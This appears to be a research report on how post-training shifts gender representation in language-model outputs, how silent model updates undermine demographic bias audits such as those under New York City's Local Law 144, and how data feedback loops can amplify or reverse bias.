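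3. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass a check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

Ettinger and colleagues present these stages mainly as ways to improve mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation. A change in the gender of fictional workers could therefore be a side effect of post-training rather than an intended demographic correction.

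### The odds of a female character

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 as a base model and after each of the three stages of post-training. They asked for stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, and did not specify gender. They collected 20 stories per prompt at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 9,600 across the four versions of the model. A second language model labelled each main character as male, female or neither. On a separate set of stories whose prompts did specify a gender, its labels matched that gender 90.5% of the time.

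The odds of a female character are the number of women divided by the number of men. These odds were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. How much these odds ratios change the percentage of women depends on the starting share. If 20% of a base model's characters are women, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. After reinforcement learning, the odds would be 0.25 × 3.14, or 0.785, and the share of women would be 0.785/1.785, or 44%.

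| Women's share in the base model (example) | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

When the odds that a character is a woman roughly triple, the share of women less than triples. It rises by 26 percentage points in an evenly split occupation, but by only seven in one where 90% of the characters were already women.

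The rise over the base model is clear, since all three 95% confidence intervals start at 1.65 or higher, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no change. The differences between the later stages are less certain because the published intervals compare each stage only with the base model. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 73% of the total rise on the log-odds scale, where the changes from successive stages add up.

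Some of that first jump may come from the prompts. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a text to continue, beginning "I am thinking of someone who is a …". Only the three later checkpoints received identical prompts, which told them to write a story. Between the first and last of these, the odds rose by a factor of 1.36. All the prompts also asked the model to fill in missing details such as gender, which an ordinary user is unlikely to do. The odds exclude stories labelled "neither", so they could also change if the model avoided gender more or less often.

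Post-training enlarged an existing surplus of women rather than overcorrecting a shortage. In a wider test of 84 occupations, women already made up a larger share of workers in the base model's stories than in the US workforce for nearly every occupation. The researchers had chosen the 15 occupations partly from early tests of the base model, deliberately including some male-dominated jobs that it tended to give to women, but the result for all 84 shows that this choice did not create the surplus.

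### What word counts can't explain

Gadhia and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data for the cause of the first jump. They counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones. The ratio of female to male words, 1.077, is far below the factor of 2.31 by which the odds rose. Mentions of occupations in the data were mostly male, which would suggest a change in the opposite direction.

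The evidence from job mentions is weaker than it looks, because the researchers classified the text of users' requests, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers. A request that calls an engineer "he" is therefore weak evidence of the gender the model learned to give engineers. Counting characters by gender in the example stories would be a better test.

Even a better count might not predict the outputs. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, including a version of OLMo 3, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "lighthouse", "keeper" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. They found these words in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (about 4%) in OLMo 3's post-training data.

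Within that small set, the words were more common in the later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference optimisation and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. A few examples can therefore have a large influence if training favours them, although Hamilton and Mimno did not establish why training favoured these ones. They suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving a narrow range of safe stories.

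The same process could affect gender, because a model that reuses a few stock names will also reuse the genders they suggest. Mara and Elara are usually women's names. But Elias was the most common of the three names, and the prompts did not specify an occupation, so the study doesn't show that stock names caused the rise in female workers.

### An earlier OLMo model leaned the other way

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had run a similar comparison on the first OLMo model in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, with 220 occupations and more than three million generated texts. They compared the texts with a sample of Dolma, the model's pre-training data, which is the baseline that matters most for a feedback loop.

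In that data, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Averaged over occupations, women's share in the base model's texts was 8.5 percentage points lower than in the data. After supervised fine-tuning it was 10.5 points higher than in the data, and after preference optimisation it was 27.1 points higher.

These figures show how post-training could determine the direction of drift. If a new data pool were nine parts old data and one part generated text, women's average share would fall by about 0.9 points with text from the base model and rise by about 2.7 points with text from the final model. The calculation is approximate because the researchers counted gendered words near the job title in the data but classified whole texts in the outputs, leaving out any that mentioned both genders or neither.

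The average of the fine-tuning data again does not explain the result by itself, since 61% of the data's gendered associations with occupations were male. But the data was more balanced than Dolma, and this could have shifted the model's output towards women.

The preference data offers a more specific explanation. Male words outnumbered female ones in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference optimisation trains a model on the difference between the two, so data that mentions more men than women can still teach it to write about more women if the rejected answers are more skewed towards men. Thaler and colleagues suggest this as a cause but did not test it by training a model on altered pairs.

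Both generations of OLMo shifted towards women during post-training, but one base model started with a higher share of women than the workforce figures and the other with a lower share. The studies' different methods may account for some of that difference. The older study gave its base model short openings such as "The [occupation] went to" and counted gendered words. The newer one used a long prompt that mentioned gender and had a language model classify the stories.

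The training data had also changed. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included example instructions and step-by-step reasoning in a late phase of OLMo 3's base training. If earlier chatbots wrote some of this material, it could have passed on their tendency to favor female characters. The base model would then already carry some effects of other models' post-training. This would be the kind of feedback loop that experiments on recursive training create on purpose.

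AI-written stories in the original web data are a less likely source. The name Elara appeared 1.2 times per million words in the fiction Hamilton and Mimno found in OLMo 3's pre-training data, compared with 1,221 times in the stories they generated. If AI-written stories on the web used the name as often as current models do, they would make up about 0.1% of that fiction. This is a rough estimate because older chatbots may have used other names more often.

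### Other models do not all shift towards women

Other research suggests that post-training may not always favour women. Some developers use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that on one test of gender and occupations, six of 16 reward models leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear preference. It concludes that gender preference was largely specific to individual training runs. A developer could therefore change the gender balance of its language model's outputs just by repeating the training with a new reward model.

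The reward models agreed more on another test of whether they favoured stereotypical statements. Twelve of the 16 preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred its opposite. Reward models can therefore share stereotypes even when they differ in which gender they favour.

In models that also accept pictures, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can weaken the representation of women. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) measured the strength of the "female" signal in Qwen2-VL-7B's internal numbers as the model processed an image. For jobs stereotyped as female, this signal faded towards the output, and more so in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model. When the tuned model received only the name of a job such as nurse, with no picture, the signal grew stronger.

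*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found a more welcome effect in the jobs that models recommend to people. Instruction-tuned models based on Llama showed much less gender bias than the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The base versions of Llama 3 often linked particular pronouns to stereotypical occupations. This result is about how models divide recommendations between men and women, so it doesn't conflict with a rise in the number of female characters.

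The preference for female characters also depends on the kind of story. In 23,800 completions of stories about animals, *Neutrality Bites* (2026) found that models often avoided assigning a gender by repeating the animal's name or using neutral pronouns. When they assigned one, it was overwhelmingly male. An auditor therefore can't infer from stories about human workers that a model favors female characters in general.

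### Level and slope

A shift towards women can leave job stereotypes in place. The example below shows the percentage of women in four occupations, in the workforce and in three versions of a model.

| | Workforce | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 10 | 2 | 22 | 10 |
| Occupation B | 30 | 22 | 42 | 38 |
| Occupation C | 50 | 42 | 62 | 66 |
| Occupation D | 70 | 62 | 82 | 94 |
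| Level (average) | 40 | 32 | 52 | 52 |
| Average gap to the workforce | | −8 | +12 | +12 |
| Slope | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Version 2 adds 20 points to women's share of every occupation in Version 1. The average skew changes from eight points too few women to 12 points too many, but the differences between occupations stay the same. The slope also stays at 1.0, so women's share rises by one point in the outputs for each point it rises in the workforce. Version 3 has the same average skew as Version 2 but exaggerates the differences between occupations. It shows women in 94% of cases for occupation D and 10% for occupation A.

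Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found that ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote a high share of female characters, but that the ranking of occupations by that share still followed familiar stereotypes. They asked each model for 75 story openings about each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name. A hand check of 3,000 stories found this method 98.8% accurate. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five.

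The researchers compared the ranking of occupations with US labour statistics and with ratings published in 2003 of how strongly people associated each job with men or women. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows five of the ten models.

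| Model | Women's average share above the workforce | Agreement with workforce order | Agreement with stereotype order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.0 points | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.5 points | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 points | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 points | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 29.2 points | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Without ties, a value of 0.66 means that two rankings agree on 83% of pairs. All ten models matched the stereotype ratings better than they matched the workforce. Part of that difference could be an artefact, because the labour statistics combine some occupations that people had rated separately, such as writer and author. The statistics therefore give both jobs the same figure, even if the models treat them differently.

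Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training. Their main evidence is that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before post-training became common, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, training data and ability. The OLMo comparisons are better evidence for this explanation because they follow one model through its training.

The OLMo studies also found that stereotypes persisted after the shift. In the older model, women's representation in preference-tuned texts exceeded that in the pre-training data by 51.8 points in the sciences but by only 10.0 points in construction, which was already mostly male. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the expertise that models display in texts linked to different demographic groups. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores without substantially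 changing the order of the groups.

### An audit whose average changes sign

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, seem at first to contradict the finding that models produce too many women. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for more than 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 US occupations. For an occupation at the middle of the range, where women hold about 36% of the jobs, their pooled analysis put women 6.1 points below the workforce. It also found exaggerated stereotypes, with a slope 0.17 above the value that would match the workforce.

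Three of the four models, however, overrepresented women. Women's share of the imagined workers was 10.7 percentage points above their share of the workforce in GPT-4, 9.1 above in DeepSeek and 6.9 above in Mistral, but 7.6 below in Gemini. The simple average of these figures is 4.8 points above the workforce share, and the audit describes women as modestly overrepresented on average across occupations.

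The statistical method explains part of the conflict. The researchers used a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that unusually influence the result. Their appendix also reports an ordinary regression, whose coefficients imply that Gemini was about 1.5 points above the workforce, almost no difference. The other three models remain clearly above the workforce. Gemini showed women as 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. Whether Gemini's average is above or below the workforce's may depend on how much weight such occupations receive.

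Averages are also unstable because the models rarely mixed men and women within an occupation. In at least half of the occupations, every DeepSeek and Mistral profile had the same gender. If a new version changed one such occupation from all men to all women, the average share of women across 41 occupations would rise by 2.4 percentage points.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the model's output was the opposite of the majority in the workforce, and 20 of these reversals favoured women. For example, all four models made most chefs women, although women hold 23% of chef jobs. van der Linden and colleagues connect Gemini's reversals to its documented diversity tuning, but the document they cite is Google's explanation of its 2024 image generator. It doesn't establish how Google trained the text model, and the audit included no versions from before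 post-training.

### Measures that stay comparable between versions

The order of occupations is the most stable of these measures. It stays the same if the same amount is added to every job or all the odds are multiplied by the same number. But it doesn't reveal exaggeration, since all three versions in the numerical example rank the jobs identically. It also loses detail when a model produces only men or only women for many occupations, because those occupations tie.

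The direction of the slope was consistent too. All four models in the persona audit exaggerated gender differences between occupations, although Gemini did so only slightly. The size of the slope is harder to compare, because it depends on the scale. For example, if women make up 5%, 50% and 90% of a base model's characters in three jobs, multiplying the odds by 3.14 changes these shares to 14%, 76% and 97%. The gap between the first two jobs grows from 45 to 62 points, while the gap between the last two shrinks from 40 to 21. Neither gap changes when measured in log odds. An auditor should therefore choose one scale before comparing versions.

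Scores that measure only the distance from equal shares do not show whether men or women are overrepresented. For computing and mathematics jobs, Thaler and colleagues report a distance of 0.37 for the base model, 0.01 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.18 after preference optimisation. The base model had a surplus of men, but the preference-optimised model had a surplus of women, so the rise from 0.01 to 0.18 was not a partial return to the original bias.

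The average gap between the models and the workforce does show such a reversal, but its sign also changed with the OLMo generation and the choice of regression. A sign change between two versions is meaningful only if the prompts, occupations and counting rules stayed the same. Even then, a feedback loop is only one possible cause, because post-training can move the average by tens of points within a single generation.

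## Models that change under an unchanged name

Repeating an audit with the same prompts and occupations measures change properly only if the auditor also knows which model produced the answers. A dated name such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" usually refers to a fixed version, or snapshot, whereas the provider can point an alias to different versions over time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the alias "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek kept in service for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

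A model can change a lot on one task and very little on another while keeping the same name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. Answers under the same model name had changed considerably on coding tasks, mathematics problems and sensitive questions, according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and found largely consistent answers.

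Facchini distinguishes two ways the answers given under a model's name can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, for example with a new safety filter or different default settings. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter but left the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, unchanged. In product drift, the name starts to refer to a different model or stops working. For example, on 8 October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

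An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell these mechanisms apart, although they have different implications for a feedback loop. A loop through training data requires new training, so it can't explain version drift, but product drift can bring in a model trained on newer data.

### A simulated investor, tested three times

Facchini's prompt told a language model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each of the 36 names suggested a woman or a man of White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma origin. The university was either Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

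Each model received every combination of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model and pitch. The test ran on four models on 14 September 2025 and on six on 14 September 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones from other industries. The three rounds totalled 248,400 requests over 13 months.

By the second round, the dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs. Together AI, a hosting company, had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the service that had provided access to it.

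### Gender, origin and university in GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 funded every founder on all three dates, so any bias could appear only in the amounts, and an audit comparing acceptance rates would have missed it.

The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A positive number means the group named first received more.

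| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university vs other | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women vs men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French vs White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma vs White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish vs White American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese vs White American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx vs White American | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

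The premium for an elite university remained, at about four fifths of its earlier size. In euros, it fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Nearly all of that fall came from the gap between Harvard and Utah, which shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps between Oxford and Sussex and between Tsinghua and Harbin hardly changed. Facchini made this breakdown only as an exploratory check.

The results for gender were different. Women received slightly more than men on every date. Converted from *d* back into euros, the gap was roughly €6,500 in 2025 and €7,700 in 2026. It then fell by at least as much over the following five weeks, so the rise may be ordinary variation between runs. A further test ruled out a change in *d* as large as 0.2 in either direction.

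The origin effects changed most. In 2025 all five groups received more than founders with White American names, but a year later only the Roma premium was still clearly above zero, and the French premium had disappeared. The five changes are not independent, because every comparison uses the same six White American names. If GPT-4.1 had only started giving more to founders with those names, all five premiums would have fallen.

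The small number of names also makes each result less certain. Thousands of answers can establish how a model treats Marie Martin or Jake Williams, but only three names represent each combination of gender and origin. When Facchini treated the names as the units of evidence and corrected for testing nine effects, no single change was statistically significant, although the nine effects together differed between the two years (p = 0.005). The audit therefore gives good evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but weaker evidence about which parts of it changed.

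The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't have caused the change. Facchini's program did not record in 2025 which model the service reported, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far. But if OpenAI kept the snapshot's weights fixed, as the dated name implies, no training took place between the two tests that could have created a feedback loop. Any change beyond chance must then have come from how OpenAI delivered the model.

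### The original models and their successors

Facchini also compared each original model with the one its provider offered a year later. The OpenAI comparison is the cleanest because both models were tested on the same day. The models in the other pairs were tested a year apart.

| Older and newer model | Elite premium, *d* | Elite premium, euros | Premium for women, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
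| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

The two measures of the elite premium agree only for DeepSeek. At OpenAI, *d* fell slightly while the gap in euros almost doubled, because the newer model's amounts varied much more. At Mistral, *d* more than doubled while the gap in euros shrank, because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000.

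This also affects the result for gender. Facchini notes that the premium for women increased in three of the four pairs, which is true when the premium is measured by *d*. Multiplying each *d* by the spread of the model's amounts gives a rough premium in euros, which rose at OpenAI and DeepSeek, fell at Google, and stayed at about €7,400 at Mistral. Only DeepSeek's increase was statistically significant after correction for all the tests.

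DeepSeek's elite premium also shifted from how much founders received to whether they were funded at all. The older model funded graduates of elite universities seven percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who measured bias only by the amount per funded founder would have reported a large improvement.

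Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same model name in runs five weeks apart, in September and October 2026, but its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and its premium for women from 0.41 to 0.50. The share of responses giving €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so this could be a change at Anthropic or an unusually large random swing. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run.

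The October round tested whether the premium for women depended on the industry. The premium was clearly positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. It was unrelated to women's share of employment in the industry, with an estimated change in *d* of −0.007 for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share. In this test, the models favored women in general instead of following the differences between fields. However, the pitches covered only six industries, a small number for estimating a slope.

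### A class of models or a generation

Facchini concludes that bias persists across a class of models, but that audit evidence applies only to the model tested and goes out of date. The evidence that audits go out of date is strong. In all four pairs, the newer model's pattern of effects differed significantly from the older one's. A year after the first round, Facchini could repeat the test on only one of the four original models under the same name and through the same service.

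The evidence for persistence rests mainly on the elite premium, which was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch. But Facchini chose that premium for the study partly because it was already present in every model, so finding it in the 2025 models does not test the theory. Finding it in their successors does, though the test is weaker than it appears because the hypotheses were finalized after the first two rounds of data were in.

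Women also received more than men in all 16 runs, but this preference could belong to one generation of language models rather than to all of them. Every model in the investment test came out in November 2024 or later. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, most of the newer models favoured women but GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, so an auditor who had tested only GPT-3.5-turbo could have concluded the opposite with equal confidence. The vanished premium for French names is a smaller example, within a single snapshot, of a preference that did not last.

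Developers' corrections may explain the difference. Companies come under pressure to change how their models treat women and ethnic minorities, but few people complain that a model prefers Harvard graduates. Facchini attributes the elite premium to training data that reflects investors' past behavior, and a pattern from such data would tend to persist from one model to the next if developers didn't correct it. Similarly, Iso and colleagues found that gender and racial bias almost disappeared in later versions of Meta's Llama models, while the type of college came to affect scores in more occupations. If this explanation is right, the claim about classes holds best for biases that developers leave alone and least well for the occupational skew that they keep adjusting.

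### What outsiders can check

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. They scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement notices and similar matters. The companies averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23.

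All nine companies use names that contain a version or date, but only five document a way to request a version that will not silently change. Two publish which snapshot each alias currently stands for. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

None of the nine lets an outsider link a response to the version the company evaluated. In its safety report on GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI does not explain there which of the two, if either, that snapshot corresponds to. Anthropic comes closest by identifying the released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7 as the one it evaluated, but a customer still can't verify that an answer came from that snapshot with the same system prompt and filters.

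Such a link is technically possible, at least for the model itself. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later confirm that the service is running exactly the same files.

One person assigned the scores and a second checked the evidence behind them. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models more often. Abraham and Bucknall were concerned with companies' safety evaluations and did not test demographic outputs. But the changes they list could easily affect such outputs, as other audits suggest.

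| Unseen change | How it could alter who appears or gets chosen | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds or removes an instruction to vary the people shown | OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions to diversify DALL·E 3's pictures |
| Filter | Blocks some outputs, which changes the mix of those that remain | Gemini refused many requests for pictures of white people in 2024 |
| Routing | Sends a request to a different model | Two Llama models released four months apart had race gaps of −3.01 and −0.16 points |
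| Retrieval | Gives the model facts about a group before it answers | Wikipedia facts made DALL·E 3's historical groups more accurate |
| Reasoning budget | Lets the model work on an answer for longer or shorter | Step-by-step reasoning removed a race gap in one hiring test |

Filters and refusals sometimes change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. In August 2025, a month before the first investment test, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse material about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The monitoring didn't cover occupations, but a filter that affected certain groups or jobs could distort an audit just as abruptly.

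Terms of service can also limit frequent testing. Six of the nine companies forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

### A year-long audit in New York City

Such changes cause a practical problem where a law accepts an audit as evidence for a fixed period. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if it has undergone a bias audit "no more than one year prior to the use", and must publish a summary of the results.

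Suppose an employer's screening tool runs on the dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 and an auditor tests it on 14 September 2026. The audit stays within the one-year limit until September 2027, but OpenAI has scheduled the snapshot to shut down on 14 January 2027. For the last eight months of the year, the tool would have to run on a model that the auditor never tested, while the published summary would still describe the retired one. The time limit alone doesn't settle whether the law would treat it as the same tool after the model changes.

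The difference could be large. The law doesn't cover investment decisions, but in Facchini's test of them, switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol almost doubled the elite premium in euros. In hiring, where bias changed direction between model generations, an old audit could even identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

Employers get limited warning when a model changes. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of six companies and found stated notice periods from none to six months. OpenAI promised six months for models like GPT-4.1 but gave three without stating a reason, although its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Three months may be enough to audit a replacement, but developers often introduce a new filter or default setting without giving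 a date, so the employer wouldn't know to audit again.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, but the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited these gaps in an August overview of employers' legal duties.

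The department has since gained money, staff and a research division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies in November 2026 to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should catch more employers who have no audit. To catch an employer whose eight-month-old audit describes a retired model, the department would also need a record of which model the tool used on each date. The AI provider may be the only party able to supply that record.

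## Experiments that build the feedback loop

Outsiders can't see how much of a commercial model's output ends up in its successors' training data, so some researchers build the loop themselves. They decide how many generated examples enter each round of training, or which pictures participants see, and measure what changes. These experiments use small models, simple datasets and short exposures, so their effect sizes don't carry over to commercial services. They are more useful for finding out what makes a loop grow, fade or change direction.

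### Labels that return as training data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies models that label existing examples. In one case it describes, some people let a program tag their photos before posting them, others write the tags themselves, and the developer later trains a new version of the program on both sets of photos.

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women who work in health care. Two thirds are tagged "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two jobs. A model trained to maximize accuracy will tag every new picture "nurse", because that tag is right two times out of three. If adding these pictures doubles the size of the dataset, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that assigns "nurse" at random to two thirds of the new pictures would be right only about 56% of the time, but the share tagged "nurse" would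 stay at 67%.

Text generators can behave like the first of these models. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, DeepSeek and Mistral often gave every fictional worker in an occupation the same gender. If such profiles entered a training set, they would push each occupation further towards the gender the model had assigned.

Taori and Hashimoto also worked out how far a loop can drift. They call a model faithful if its outputs have nearly the same bias as the data it learned from, and δ is the most by which the two can differ. It measures the model's own distortion. In each round, people add *m* new examples and the model adds *k*. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

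(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ

If people and the model add equal numbers of examples, the factor is 2. If the model adds 80% of them, the factor is 5, so a two-point distortion can grow to at most ten points, no matter how many rounds follow. The limit exists because each round of human examples pulls the data back towards the original mix. Without new human examples, *m* is zero and the formula gives no limit.

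The bound restricts only the size of the difference, so with a limit of ten points, a group's share could end up ten points too high or too low. The direction depends on the model's distortion, and the experiments produced drift in both directions.

One experiment used imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and the people taking part. In the activities the dataset associated mostly with women, 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model trained on this data predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In the activities associated mostly with men, the model came to predict "male" more often. Women's level across all activities could therefore have stayed the same while the slope became steeper. The bound was not useful here, because 70% plus twice the initial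 distortion of 20 points is more than 100%.

In a test with the language model GPT-2, a classifier labelled 23% of the human-written text as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's text. The toxic share fell to 11.5% when the researchers repeatedly trained the model on the most probable continuations it could find, but stayed at 14.5% when the model drew its words at random from the likely ones.

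The same test also produced a drift larger than the bound allowed. With the most-probable method, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too small.

### Adding a developer's correction

The bound does not account for developers adjusting the outputs before anyone sees them. The equations below add this correction. They are this report's own illustration and use invented numbers.

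Let *d* be women's share of the data pool for one occupation, and *h* their share of the new human-made material. The model shifts the share it has learned by a distortion *a*, which is negative if it shows fewer women than its data. The developer then adds a correction *c*. Women's share of the outputs is

*y* = *d* + *a* + *c*

The next pool mixes human-made material with these outputs, which make up a fraction *w* of it:

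*d′* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

The pool settles when *d′* equals *d*. Solving for that value gives

*d* = *h* + *w*(*a* + *c*) / (1 − *w*)

Suppose women appear in 30% of human-made pictures of programmers (*h* = 30), the model lowers their share by ten points (*a* = −10), and generated pictures make up a fifth of each new pool (*w* = 0.2). Without a correction, 20% of the first model's pictures show women, and the next pool contains 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28%. The pool falls to 27.6% one round later and settles at 27.5%. With a correction that adds 25 points, 45% of the first model's pictures show women. The pool rises to 33%, then to 33.6%, and settles at 33.75%.

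The drift reverses when *c* exceeds −*a*, which here is ten points. At exactly ten points, the correction cancels the distortion and the pool stays at 30%. As in the one-round example, women's share of the workforce doesn't affect the direction of the drift.

The uncorrected case also shows where the factor in Taori and Hashimoto's bound comes from. Since *w* is *k* / (*m* + *k*), their factor equals 1 / (1 − *w*), or 1.25 in this example. As women's share of the pool falls, their share of the outputs drops from 20% to 17.5%. This widens the gap below the human share from 10 points to 12.5, which is 1.25 times the original distortion. Taori and Hashimoto let the pool grow from round to round instead of replacing it. With a constant distortion, a growing pool would settle at the same share, but more slowly.

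In this example the loop lowers women's share of the outputs by 2.5 points over several rounds, whereas switching on the correction raises it by 25 points at once.

### Offsets, targets and over-reactions

Pagan and colleagues point out that fairness corrections often work at first but become less effective over many rounds, because their designers assumed the system would not change. How a correction performs over time depends partly on whether it responds to changes in the data.

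The gain measures how much of a deviation in the pool carries over to the next round. Suppose an unusual batch of photographs raises women's share of the pool by ten percentage points. With a gain of 0.2, their share of the next pool is two points higher than it would otherwise have been, and their share of the one after that is 0.4 points higher. The table compares four policies for the programmer example.

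| Correction | Women in the first outputs | Women in the next pool | Pool settles at | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28% | 27.5% | 0.2 |
| Fixed offset of 25 points | 45% | 33% | 33.75% | 0.2 |
| Fixed target of 50% | 50% | 34% | 34% | 0 |
| Target of 50%, with twice the necessary correction | 80% | 40% | 38.3% | −0.2 |

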